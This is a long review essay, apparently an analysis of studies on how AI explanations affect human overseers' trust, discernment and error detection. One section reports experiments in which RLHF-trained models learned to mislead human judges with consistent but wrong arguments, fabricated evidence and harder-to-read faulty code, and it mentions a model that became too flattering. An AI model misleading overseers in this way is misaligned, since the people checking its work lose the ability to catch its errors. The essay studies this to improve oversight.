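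The last term, m, is the effect of the explanation. The paper writes it as exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily the student is swayed. Without an explanation, m is 1 and the equation is Bayes' rule. In that case, a student who gave the recommended drug a 30% probability beforehand should raise her estimate to 82%. If the explanation makes m equal to 1.5, her estimate rises to 87%.

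The model assumes that q is the same on average for right and wrong advice, so m carries no information about the truth. Khanna and colleagues argue for this assumption from how language models work. Their results fit the assumption but don't test it directly. A direct test would require measuring how convincing each explanation seemed.

To estimate how much weight students gave the AI, the paper asks what accuracy a perfect follower of Bayes' rule would have to believe in to move as far as the student did. This is her implied accuracy:

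implied accuracy = L / (L + 4), where L = posterior odds / prior odds

The paper illustrates the measure with a student who goes from 30% to 85%. It wrongly gives her implied accuracy as about 0.85, twelve points above the AI's true accuracy. Her odds go from 0.43 to 5.67, so L is 13.2 and her implied accuracy is 13.2 / 17.2, or about 0.77, which means she overrates the AI by four points. A student who believed the AI was 85% accurate would have gone from 30% to 91%. The formula is correct, and the notes to the paper's results repeat it, so the error probably affects only the example.

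### Where the asymmetry lies

In the paper, explanations pushed people towards the AI's advice by nearly the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. They raised implied accuracy from 0.839 to 0.882 for right advice, a gain of 0.043, and from 0.758 to 0.792 for wrong advice, a gain the paper gives as 0.033. The "asymmetry" that the abstract presents as the main finding is therefore in the consequences of the push. Khanna and colleagues describe their mechanism as "symmetric persuasiveness".

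The paper reports a 95% interval of 0.011 to 0.078 for the wrong-advice figure, but its standard errors imply −0.011 to 0.078, so the lower bound is probably missing a minus sign. With the minus sign, the interval includes zero, and implied accuracy alone can't rule out that explanations added no weight to wrong advice. The 4.9-point fall in the probability assigned to the right drug is better evidence that they did add weight.

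Khanna and colleagues also conclude that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because beliefs moved further after wrong advice. With explanations, the distance between a student's estimates before and after the advice was 0.030 larger when the AI was right and 0.084 larger when it was wrong.

But students had more room to move when the AI was wrong, because it was more often recommending a drug they had thought unlikely. Suppose an explanation has an m of 1.4 for everyone. A student who already gave the AI's drug 60% would reach 94% without the explanation and 96% with it. A student who gave it 15% would reach 66% without it and 73% with it. The explanation moves the doubtful student more than four times as far, even though m is the same. Distances were larger for wrong advice even among students who saw no explanation (0.677 against 0.473), as we would expect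 if they had more room to move.

Implied accuracy, which accounts for the starting point, shows no loss of discernment. The gap between right and wrong advice was 0.081 without explanations and 0.090 with them. Students gave somewhat less weight to wrong advice in both conditions, perhaps because a right answer is easier to recognise than to recall. The similar gaps are consistent with the prediction that explanations make people more willing to accept advice without changing how well they judge it.

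Explanations also account for only part of the students' excess trust. Averaged over all the advice, implied accuracy was about 82% without explanations and 86% with them, while the true accuracy was 73%. Some of this excess may not be a mistake, because the instructions said only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, which is consistent with a guess of 80%.

This experiment also could not have detected asymmetric updating in the strict sense, because every explanation argued for the AI's recommendation. Students might have treated a weak explanation as evidence against the recommendation, but to detect asymmetry that way, the researchers would have needed to know which explanations were weak and how often weak ones accompany wrong answers.

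### One drug or two, and stronger or weaker students

Khanna and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, explanations harmed students' performance more if the advice expressed uncertainty. With explanations, students did 6.6 points worse when the advice came with probabilities and 3.1 points worse when it named a single drug. The researchers suggest that an explanation turns an uncertain recommendation into a persuasive story.

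The evidence for this is weak. The two losses differ by 3.5 points, and the paper's standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 3.2 points on that difference, so it could easily be chance. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities and an explanation still gave the right drug 11.6%, more than the 10.4% from students who saw a single drug and no explanation. The explanation lowered the figure more for students who saw probabilities partly because their figure was higher without it.

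The two formats also differed in content. The model treats them as equally informative, but the version with probabilities named a second drug, which may have been the right one when the AI's first choice was wrong. The formula for implied accuracy does not account for the second drug, so implied accuracy is harder to interpret in this format.

The results by format complicate the finding that explanations push people equally toward right and wrong advice. With a single recommendation, explanations raised implied accuracy by 0.043 for right advice and lowered it by 0.014 for wrong advice, which is roughly what a useful explanation would do. With probabilities, they raised it by 0.042 for right advice and by 0.080 for wrong advice. The difference between formats for wrong advice was significant only at the 10% level. The paper also gives two different counts of the cases where the AI was wrong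 in the format with probabilities, 516 in one table and 649 in another. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the pooled result is safer to rely on than the result for either format.

When the AI was wrong, explanations did more harm to students who knew more. Khanna and colleagues sorted students into quarters by how accurate they had been before seeing the advice. Explanations cut the probability on the right drug from 9.2% to 6.6% in the weakest quarter and from 25.5% to 15.5% in the strongest, a drop almost four times as large in percentage points. The proportional losses differed much less, at 28% in the weakest quarter, 39% and 40% in the middle two, and 39% in the strongest. This is roughly what would happen if explanations reduced the probability by a similar proportion for everyone. It also fits the paper's finding that students whose own first answer had been right lost the most.

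The paper draws stronger conclusions when it also divides students by confidence. Accurate but unsure students, whom it calls "humble experts", gained 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, for a net loss of 0.7. Inaccurate but confident students gained 14.9 and lost 3.7, for a net gain of 9.9. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. Their regression doesn't confirm that explanations harm competent students more when the AI is wrong, since the estimated extra loss is 9.3 points with a standard error of 6.3.

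### Bad explanations and dishonest ones

If any reason were enough to persuade people, a bad reason should work as well as a good one. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 160 people to identify the architectural style of buildings in photographs as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group got no advice. The other three got an AI's answer, which was always right, either alone, with a correct explanation, or with an explanation that described a different style. The wrong explanations mentioned only things visible in the photograph, so a glance at the picture wouldn't reveal that they were wrong.

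People were right on 60.8% of the photographs without advice, 87.9% with the answer alone, 92.5% with a correct explanation, and 86.0% with a wrong one. The difference between correct and wrong explanations was statistically significant, but wrong explanations made no detectable difference compared with the answer alone. So these people responded at least partly to the content of the explanations, although most were beginners. They could check the explanations against a description of the three styles, which they could open while they worked.

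This is evidence against the crudest form of the view, that any explanation persuades people. It doesn't test whether a good-sounding explanation can persuade people of a wrong answer, because the AI never gave a wrong answer. The wrong explanations may also have left participants with a worse understanding of the styles. When the researchers later asked participants to describe them, those who had seen wrong explanations scored 55 out of 100, compared with 62 for those who had seen only the answers.

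*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations for wrong verdicts. In the experiment, 589 people rated how true a news headline was, from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's verdict, sometimes with an explanation, and could change their rating. To make the deceptive explanations, the researchers had GPT-3, an older model, complete the sentence "This is false because" for a true headline, or argue that a false one was true. They selected the better results.

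A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or more than 40% each. People who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers showed no clear advantage. But explanations whose logic didn't support their conclusion were less credible, which again suggests that readers pay some attention to quality.

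Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. As with the medical students, this may be because people's ratings could move further toward the wrong answer than toward the right one. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who rates a true headline 4 can rise by only one point after an honest explanation but can fall by three after a deceptive one. The comparison with bare verdicts doesn't have this problem, because both groups saw the same wrong verdicts.

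### Training a model to win approval

The view is strongest if a model's explanations for wrong answers are as convincing as those for right ones. Bansal and colleagues arranged this by hand for the law school questions, and Khanna and colleagues assumed it. The way companies train models also gives us reason to expect equally convincing explanations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing one, this training rewards convincing answers whether or not they are right.

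Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small models with RLHF. One chose between two answers to questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. People judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to judge an argument and ten to judge a program, which they could also run. The training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their outputs more often after it.

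| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People misjudged 58.5% of the answers from the model trained on ratings of similar arguments, which is worse than chance. They spent about as long on outputs from before and after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed its errors. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The programming model's faulty code became harder to read and more often passed the few tests that people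 wrote for it. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on whether the output was correct misled people far less often.

The paper's larger claim, that ordinary training produces this result by accident, is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reading model received only the opening of each passage. In about 86% to 88% of cases, that opening didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it couldn't reward truth, only arguments that sounded right.

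Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general chatbot preferences, this time with the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it hadn't improved in the original experiment. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't test any human judges. They accept that training for approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are greatly overstated. They also found shortened inputs in the programming task, though they doubt this explains most of the effect there.

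The forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say developers with less computing power often have to shorten inputs. They also say they hid the passage from the reward model on purpose, because a person with little time can't check a long document either.

The critique doesn't change the finding that people accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. The experiment therefore shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the model can't find the right answer and its judge can't check. It provides little evidence of how often this happens in commercial models. Overseers face the greatest risk on questions that are too hard for the model and take them too long to check.

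Training for approval can also reward agreement. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer responses that matched their own beliefs, based on human ratings that Anthropic had collected. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. A model with this tendency might give each overseer the explanation she is most ready to accept, so its persuasiveness could depend on her prior beliefs.

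## The view that overseers accept explanations that fit what they already believe

The confirmatory view holds that overseers scrutinize an explanation less when it matches what they already think. The same text would therefore persuade some overseers more than others, even if the model didn't adapt its explanations to each reader.

An explanation can match an overseer's beliefs in its conclusion or in its premises. Suppose a loan officer expects an applicant to repay, but the model predicts a default, with a chart showing missed payments as the reason. She disagrees with the prediction but already believes that missed payments matter. Some experiments studied explanations whose conclusions conflicted with participants' beliefs, others studied explanations whose premises did, and their results differ.

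This view predicts that an overseer will also reject sound answers when the explanation contradicts something she believes, so explanations won't always favour the AI.

### An investment game

The main evidence on feature attributions comes from two experiments in *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023). In the first, 607 people recruited online played investors. In each round, each investor had 10 units of money and saw ten traits of a borrower, such as competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. The investor could keep the money or invest it. An investment returned 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study.

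Participants made 10 decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, then 10 more alone about the same borrowers as in the first 10. One group saw only the predictions, and the other also saw LIME bars showing how much each trait counted toward the prediction. Nobody got feedback.

Bauer and colleagues inferred what these participants believed about each trait from how strongly it predicted each person's decisions to invest, rather than by asking them. A change between the first ten decisions and the last ten shows what people retained after the AI was removed.

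People tended from the start to avoid competitive borrowers and favour patient ones, and the LIME bars matched both tendencies. After seeing the bars, they gave competitiveness 149% more weight than before and patience 59% more. People had relied most on agreeableness, but the bars showed it as having almost no importance. They cut the weight they gave it by 45% while the bars were on the screen, then returned to their old habit once the bars were gone. The group that saw only predictions didn't significantly change how it weighed any trait.

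This looks like confirmatory asymmetry, but the comparison rests on two traits that matched and one that clashed. The matching bars were also long, showing that a trait mattered, while the clashing bars were short, showing that a trait didn't. People may simply remember long bars more easily than short ones.

The explanations made people worse investors. Both groups initially made the better choice about 60% of the time. With the AI's help, the prediction-only group rose to 63.1%, while the group that also saw explanations fell to 57.5%. In the last ten decisions, the figures were 62.7% and 56.5%.

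Most of the damage came from decisions about highly competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that such a borrower would repay, people who saw explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who didn't. Yet these borrowers repaid almost as often as the rest (77.4% compared with 79.8%). The bars had confirmed a mistaken belief about competitive people, and participants used that belief to reject predictions that were mostly right. An overseer can evidently accept one part of an explanation and, because of it, reject the prediction the explanation was meant to support. Overall, explanations reduced the weight people gave to the AI's prediction by 27%.

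### Estate agents and apartment prices

The second experiment measured beliefs directly. Bauer and colleagues recruited 153 people from the German property trade, with an average of 13.8 years of experience, to estimate asking prices per square metre in Frankfurt and Cologne. The apartments differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. For four apartments, participants used sliders to show how much they thought each feature raised or lowered the price, up to €2,500 either way, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

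The professionals then priced eight other apartments. One group had no help, one saw an AI's predicted price, and one saw the prediction along with SHAP values in euros for the three features. Finally, everyone set the sliders for the original four apartments again, without help. On average, people who had seen only predictions moved their sliders about as much as those who had no AI (€165 and €166), while those who had seen SHAP values moved them by €299.

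To find out which SHAP values people adopted, the researchers treated each final belief as a mixture:

posterior = a × prior + (1 − a) × SHAP value

They called a SHAP value confirming if it had the same sign as the participant's prior, for instance if both gave a balcony a positive value. About half of the SHAP values were confirming. The table gives the pull of the SHAP values, estimated by regression. A pull of 0.30 means that an extra €100 in the SHAP value raised the participant's final estimate by €30.

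| Participant's prior belief | Pull when the SHAP value conflicted | Pull when it confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The gap for low-confidence beliefs isn't statistically significant. For high-confidence beliefs, a confirming value had about three times the pull of a conflicting one.

Bauer and colleagues argue that someone who follows Bayes' rule wouldn't weigh an explanation by whether it agrees with her. But she might have reason to, because a SHAP value with the opposite sign to her prior is usually further from it, and it can be reasonable to doubt a source whose reading is far from what one already knows. If a participant thinks a balcony adds €300, a SHAP value of +€500 is €200 away and one of −€500 is €800 away. The paper also tries a stricter definition of "confirming", but it requires the SHAP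 value to be close to the prior, so it still doesn't separate agreement from distance.

Participants who were confident in a belief gave less weight to evidence against it, but not to evidence for it. Being sure of a belief should reduce the weight someone gives to both. This asymmetry is the study's best sign of a real bias, though it is based on 222 slider settings, all from the about 59 people who saw SHAP values.

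Participants also applied what they took from the explanations to a market the AI had no data on. The SHAP values had attributed about +€652 to a high share of Green voters and −€613 to a low share. Participants then priced an apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany with a very different market. In a district with few Green voters, those who had seen SHAP values estimated €3,140 on average, against €5,141 for those who had seen only predictions. In a district with many Green voters, they estimated €6,092 against €4,600, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Overall, their estimates were no more or less accurate than the other group's.

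### Later work on attributions

The second experiment partly replicates the first, with different people, a different task, and SHAP instead of LIME. No independent team appears to have repeated the central measurement of what people believe about each feature before and after they see an attribution.

The closest later study, *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), took place in a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors saw a model's estimate of whether a newly unemployed person would still be out of work a year later. At three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw the six features that SHAP ranked highest, while 77 counsellors at three other centres saw only the estimate. Decisions were worse when the SHAP display included a feature about which counsellors held a conflicting belief. Wan and colleagues think the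 conflict draws attention to that feature and away from the others.

This study of real cases supports the idea that people use an attribution differently when it clashes with their prior beliefs. But it measured the quality of decisions, so it doesn't show whether counsellors gave the clashing feature too little weight or too much. It also randomised only six centres, so differences between them could explain some of the effect.

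*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) proposes the term "explanation confirmation bias" for judging an explanation by whether it meets one's expectations. The paper is about saliency maps, which highlight the words that mattered most to a model. While preparing the maps for their experiment, the researchers noticed that they rated a map highly when it highlighted the words they would have chosen themselves.

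Evidence about language models is thinner. Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions*, report preliminary evidence that people still preferred information that agreed with their views when they worked with a generative AI, and that the AI did not significantly change this preference. They didn't test explanations. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from GPT-4 and told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. After doing their own research online, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. They may have searched for support and read what they found generously. They may also have found pages that repeated the model's mistake, which would not be bias.

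### Planted errors in reasoning traces

The main study of reasoning traces is *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025, since revised). The study used moral judgments because readers have strong views about them and can't look up the answer. Each of 800 crowd workers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable.

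Some traces had no planted error, and the others each had one: an omission that removed a step the verdict depended on, a contradiction that reversed an earlier claim, or a hallucination that added a detail found in neither the picture nor the text. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and then how much they would trust the system.

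For each situation, the researchers also prepared one version whose verdict matched the answer in a published set of moral scenarios and one whose verdict contradicted it. The table shows how often people said the trace contained an error.

| Trace | All verdicts | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 55% | 82% |
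| Hallucination | 66% | 51% | 78% |

People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to flag an error, with a correlation of −0.29. The correlation between trust and flagging was −0.45. Park and colleagues accept in the revised paper that their findings don't show that agreement makes people less attentive. They measured agreement rather than assigning it, and did so after asking about errors, so someone who spotted a mistake may have agreed less with the verdict because of it. The planted errors did lower agreement, which averaged 4.21 after clean traces and 3.38 after hallucinations.

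The comparison between right and wrong verdicts is more informative because the researchers controlled it. For clean traces, average agreement was 5.86 with the right verdict and 2.54 with the wrong one, and the share of people who reported a non-existent error rose from 4% to 27%. So a verdict that most people reject leads them to find more fault with the reasoning, even when it contains no errors.

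Most of this is a change in how readily people accept traces. Averaged over the three kinds of error, people passed 96% of clean traces and 54% of flawed ones when the verdict was right, but 73% and 31% when it was wrong. The acceptance threshold, c, is therefore −0.93 with a right verdict and −0.05 with a wrong one. Discrimination between clean and flawed traces is 1.64 with a right verdict and 1.12 with a wrong one, but that difference is uncertain because, with 800 people spread over eight conditions, the 4% who did not pass a clean trace with a right verdict are only about four people.

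Judging a trace more harshly because it ends in a wrong verdict is partly reasonable, since a wrong answer may point to a mistake in the steps. A moral argument for a verdict that most people reject may also contain a weak premise that the researchers' checks missed. Park and colleagues didn't record participants' moral views beforehand, so they can't compare people who read the same trace with opposite beliefs. The results fit the confirmatory view but don't establish that anyone weighed the evidence incorrectly.

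The study's findings on tone have little to do with prior beliefs. The researchers reworded the traces to sound hedged, neutral or confident. People flagged errors in 50.4% of hedged traces, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while trust was the same for neutral and confident wording (2.70). These figures seem to include the clean traces, because the average for flawed traces alone is about 58%, so some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. Confident wording did not indicate whether a trace was sound, so its effect fits the view that fluent explanations persuade indiscriminately.

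Omissions were also hard to notice. People missed about 60% of them, and six AI models given the same task did worst on them too. The models had no moral intuitions to defend as a person does, which suggests that a missing step is simply harder to see than a false one. Some readers may also have thought the step too obvious to need stating. Omissions were the most common error in the traces Park and colleagues collected from the six models. The paper reports omissions in 56% to 68% of the traces, but it also reports that 23% of GPT-5.2's traces had any error, so the higher figures may be shares of the errors found.

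### How people use their intuition

Thinking aloud can show how someone reasons when an explanation conflicts with her own view, which counts of flags and slider settings can't. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud. Half guessed whether someone in the US census earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and later judged them again with an AI's prediction and an explanation. The AI was wrong on six cases.

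People overrode the AI for three reasons. Some had a strong hunch about the answer. One participant, who knew that certain truck drivers earn well, said, "So I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." Others disagreed with how the explanation treated a feature, for example when it gave education more weight than age. Others saw signs that the case was beyond the AI's ability, such as features that supported opposite predictions.

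Participants whose strong hunch matched the AI's answer decided quickly and sometimes didn't read the explanation. An overseer who already agrees with the AI may therefore miss a mistake by never looking at the step that contains it, which is a simpler cause of confirmatory error than biased reading.

When people had only a weak hunch, they studied the explanation more closely and usually deferred to the AI if they found nothing wrong. Sometimes they reinterpreted the case to fit the AI's answer. One participant saw medical words highlighted in a biography that the AI had labelled "professor", decided that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the label.

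Participants don't seem to have stuck to their first answers. With LIME explanations, in the 31 cases where a participant had been right alone and the AI was wrong, the participant ended up with a wrong answer 18 times (58%). In the 35 cases with LIME explanations where a participant had been wrong alone and the AI was right, the participant switched to the right answer 25 times (71%).

Participants commented on the 18 harmful switches. In eight, they said they had a weak hunch, and in six, they agreed with the explanation. In the other four, they followed the AI even though they disagreed with its explanation, in some cases calling the highlighted words meaningless.

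Participants rarely made the opposite mistake. Participants and the AI were both right in 95 cases with LIME explanations, and in six of these participants abandoned the right answer, mainly because they objected to something in the explanation. This is the same kind of error as overruling good predictions about competitive borrowers.

These numbers are small, and most participants had considerable experience with machine learning. Chen and colleagues also didn't test predictions without explanations, so they can't tell how many of the switches the explanations caused. Their study is more useful as an account of how people's confidence in their own answer affects whether they read, believe or ignore the reasons for a different one.

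### Medical students who disagreed with the AI

The strongest evidence against the confirmatory view is the experiment in which medical students chose drugs with and without explanations from GPT-4o. Khanna and colleagues split the results by whether the student's first answer was right. The table shows the average probability that students assigned to the right drug after seeing the advice.

| Student's first answer | AI's advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
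|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The second and third rows show the largest changes in the table. Explanations added nearly 14 points when the AI corrected a student's mistake and subtracted more than 14 when it persuaded a student to abandon a right answer. If students had resisted explanations that contradicted them, both changes would have been small.

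Percentage points exaggerate the contrast with the first row, since students who already gave the right drug 96% had almost no room to rise. Comparing odds partly corrects for this. Explanations multiplied the odds on the right drug by about 2.6 when the AI was right and the student had been wrong, but by only 1.2 when both were right. When the AI was wrong and the student had been right, explanations multiplied the odds against the right drug by about 2.1. These factors are rough because they come from group averages, but the pattern is the opposite of what the confirmatory view predicts.

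The first row is a weak test even when expressed in odds, because a student who has already put all 100 points on one drug can't add more, however persuasive she finds the explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether students gave agreeing explanations more weight than conflicting ones, but they didn't dismiss the conflicting ones. If the explanations were about as convincing for wrong answers as for right ones, as the researchers assume, students gave conflicting explanations too much weight, whereas this view predicts too little.

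*Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (Rosenbacke, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, reports similar behaviour among dermatologists across 4,905 decisions made without AI, with AI, and with AI plus explanations. The dermatologists rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI agreed with it and often did when the AI disagreed. These revisions produced large gains when the AI was right and large losses when it was wrong. Even the most accurate quarter of the dermatologists didn't reliably notice when they and the AI had made the same mistake. This last result fits the confirmatory view, but it may also occur simply because doctors have no reason to look again when the AI agrees with them.

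### Why the results differ

Across these studies, expertise doesn't consistently predict who resists explanations that conflict with their beliefs. Experienced property professionals resisted conflicting attributions and medical students gave way to conflicting explanations, but laypeople in the investment game also returned to their old view of agreeableness. Among the medical students, explanations of wrong advice did more harm to those who knew more.

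Confidence in the particular belief is a more likely explanation. The property professionals showed a clear asymmetry only where they were confident, and the participants who thought aloud ignored the AI when they had a strong hunch. The medical students faced hard questions and had reason to think the AI knew more than they did.

The type of explanation probably matters as well. A SHAP value states a feature's effect without giving a reason for it. If an agent thinks that Green voters make no difference to prices and the display shows +€652, her only reason to change her mind is the AI's authority. GPT-4o gave the medical students clinical facts, which they could accept individually while disagreeing with the recommendation. A written explanation can thus lead someone from premises she already believes to a conclusion she doesn't. Both results could be true if people resist explanations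 that contradict their premises more than explanations that contradict only their conclusion. No one has tested this by giving the same people both kinds of explanation for the same cases.

The studies also measured belief at different times. The medical students stated their probabilities just after reading the explanation, while the property professionals set their sliders after the SHAP values had gone. In the investment game, which measured belief at both points, people discounted agreeableness while the bars were on the screen and reverted only afterwards. Explanations that conflict with a reader's beliefs may therefore influence the immediate decision but have little lasting effect, while those that match are remembered. If so, the medical result is the better guide to how an overseer responds while she is reading a trace. The confirmatory effect would appear over weeks of checking,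 as she remembers the explanations that matched her beliefs.

The moral judgments differ from all of these because participants had no external standard of correctness and no information about the model's accuracy like that given to the medical students. An overseer in that position has little but her own view to judge the trace by. I expect confirmatory effects to be larger in such cases than on questions with a checkable answer, but the existing studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

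### Wanting the AI to be right

This evidence concerns what overseers believe, and no experiment on explanations appears to have given them a stake in the AI being right. Bauer and colleagues paid participants for good decisions. Khanna and colleagues paid students for accurate probabilities and donated more to patients with ALS when the students did better. Park and colleagues paid people for their time, as did Chen and colleagues. Because none of these payments depended on the AI being right, the experiments can't show whether overseers update more readily toward conclusions they want to be true.

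The investment game comes closest. A prediction that the borrower would repay was good news for the investor, who stood to double her money. Participants who saw explanations overruled more of these welcome predictions than participants who didn't. But participants could always keep their 10 units, and they lost nothing if the AI was wrong about a borrower they had refused. The result may not apply to an overseer whose reputation or workload depends on the AI being right.

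## The view that explanations help when they make errors cheap to find

Most of the explanations described so far were hard to check. Judging an argument about a law school question takes about as much thought as answering the question, and a loan officer can't look up whether missed payments should count for 12 points. If people accept wrong answers under those conditions, the cause may be the particular explanations they saw, and explanations that make errors easy to find might still help.

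### When a check is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice. An overseer can accept the AI's answer, which takes no effort, or she can engage with the task by solving it herself or checking the AI's work. She engages when she expects to gain more than it costs her. A simple version of the rule is that she checks when

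chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss from accepting an error > effort of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and an overseer earns 50 cents for each right answer. A check that never fails is worth 10 cents to her on average. If a right answer earns one cent, the same check is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would trace a path through a large maze for that. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the check easier or more likely to succeed.

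On this account, someone may accept a wrong answer even though she correctly believes it has a 20% chance of being wrong, because she decides that checking isn't worth her time. She is over-relying on the AI without updating asymmetrically. The rule also implies that people will check less as AI improves. A check worth 10 cents when the AI is wrong 20% of the time is worth half a cent when it is wrong 1% of the time.

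### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this view by asking people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI, usually 80% accurate, suggested an exit. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

The first experiment, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in easy mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25), but in hard mazes (50 by 50) people who saw it accepted fewer wrong exits. If the paper's estimates are in log odds, as they appear to be, highlighting divided the odds of accepting a wrong exit in a hard maze by about 5.7 (95% interval 2.4 to 15.8). The difference between easy and hard mazes fits the account, because an easy maze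 is quick to solve without help. But the researchers had also predicted a benefit in medium mazes, and only after seeing the results did they suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough.

The second experiment gave the route in words, such as "left, up, right". People who read these directions accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighted route, in both medium and hard mazes. The directions contained the same information, including the step through the wall, but were no better than no explanation. They weren't detectably worse either, which is some evidence against the idea that merely giving people a reason makes them accept an answer.

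In the third, the AI's route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this display accepted a wrong exit, though each saw only about three. The result shows that people reject answers they know to be wrong. The display isn't practical, because a system that can detect its own illegal moves could withhold the answer.

In the fourth experiment, 114 people each solved some hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per right answer and others for 50 cents. The larger bonus cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit by a factor of about 2.5, if the estimate is again read as log odds. Highlighting helped as before.

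The last experiment measured how much people valued an explanation. Each of 76 participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. After each choice, the program adjusted the second offer to find the amount at which the participant valued both options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. In medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about two cents.

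These experiments are good evidence that effort and reward affect how often people check. But their explanations for wrong answers always revealed the error, which real ones often don't. The account is also easy to fit to results after the fact. For example, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations didn't reduce overreliance in Bansal and colleagues' study because judging reviews was too easy and the law school arguments were too hard to follow. A stricter test would first measure how much effort the task and the explanation take, then predict where explanations will help.

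### Explanations that allow verification

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) argues more generally that an explanation improves people's decisions only as far as it lets them verify the AI's answer. For example, if an AI highlights a route through a maze, people can confirm that it chose the right exit by checking that the route reaches that exit without crossing a wall. A SHAP chart shows which inputs influenced a prediction, but doesn't let people check whether the prediction is right.

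Fok and Weld add that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify. For example, no explanation a model writes today can prove that a borrower will repay in three years. They therefore agree with the pessimists that many explanations now in use fail, but disagree about why.

### Reasoning traces that are easier to check

If the effort of checking matters, changing how a trace is displayed should change how many errors people find. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* with 125 undergraduates, who checked worked solutions to grade-school maths problems. One group read ordinary text. The other three used interactive displays that showed the reasoning as highlighted text, lines of simple code, or a diagram with arrows between quantities. All three displays kept the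 problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour.

| Display | Judgements that were right | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The first column is weak evidence, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, so the displays might have raised scores just by making students more suspicious. The second column is more convincing, since suspicion alone wouldn't help a student locate the wrong step. Students who used the displays were also slightly faster on average, but the differences weren't significant. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, fault-finding and time, which is probably a copying error, although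 its comparisons between pairs of displays do differ.

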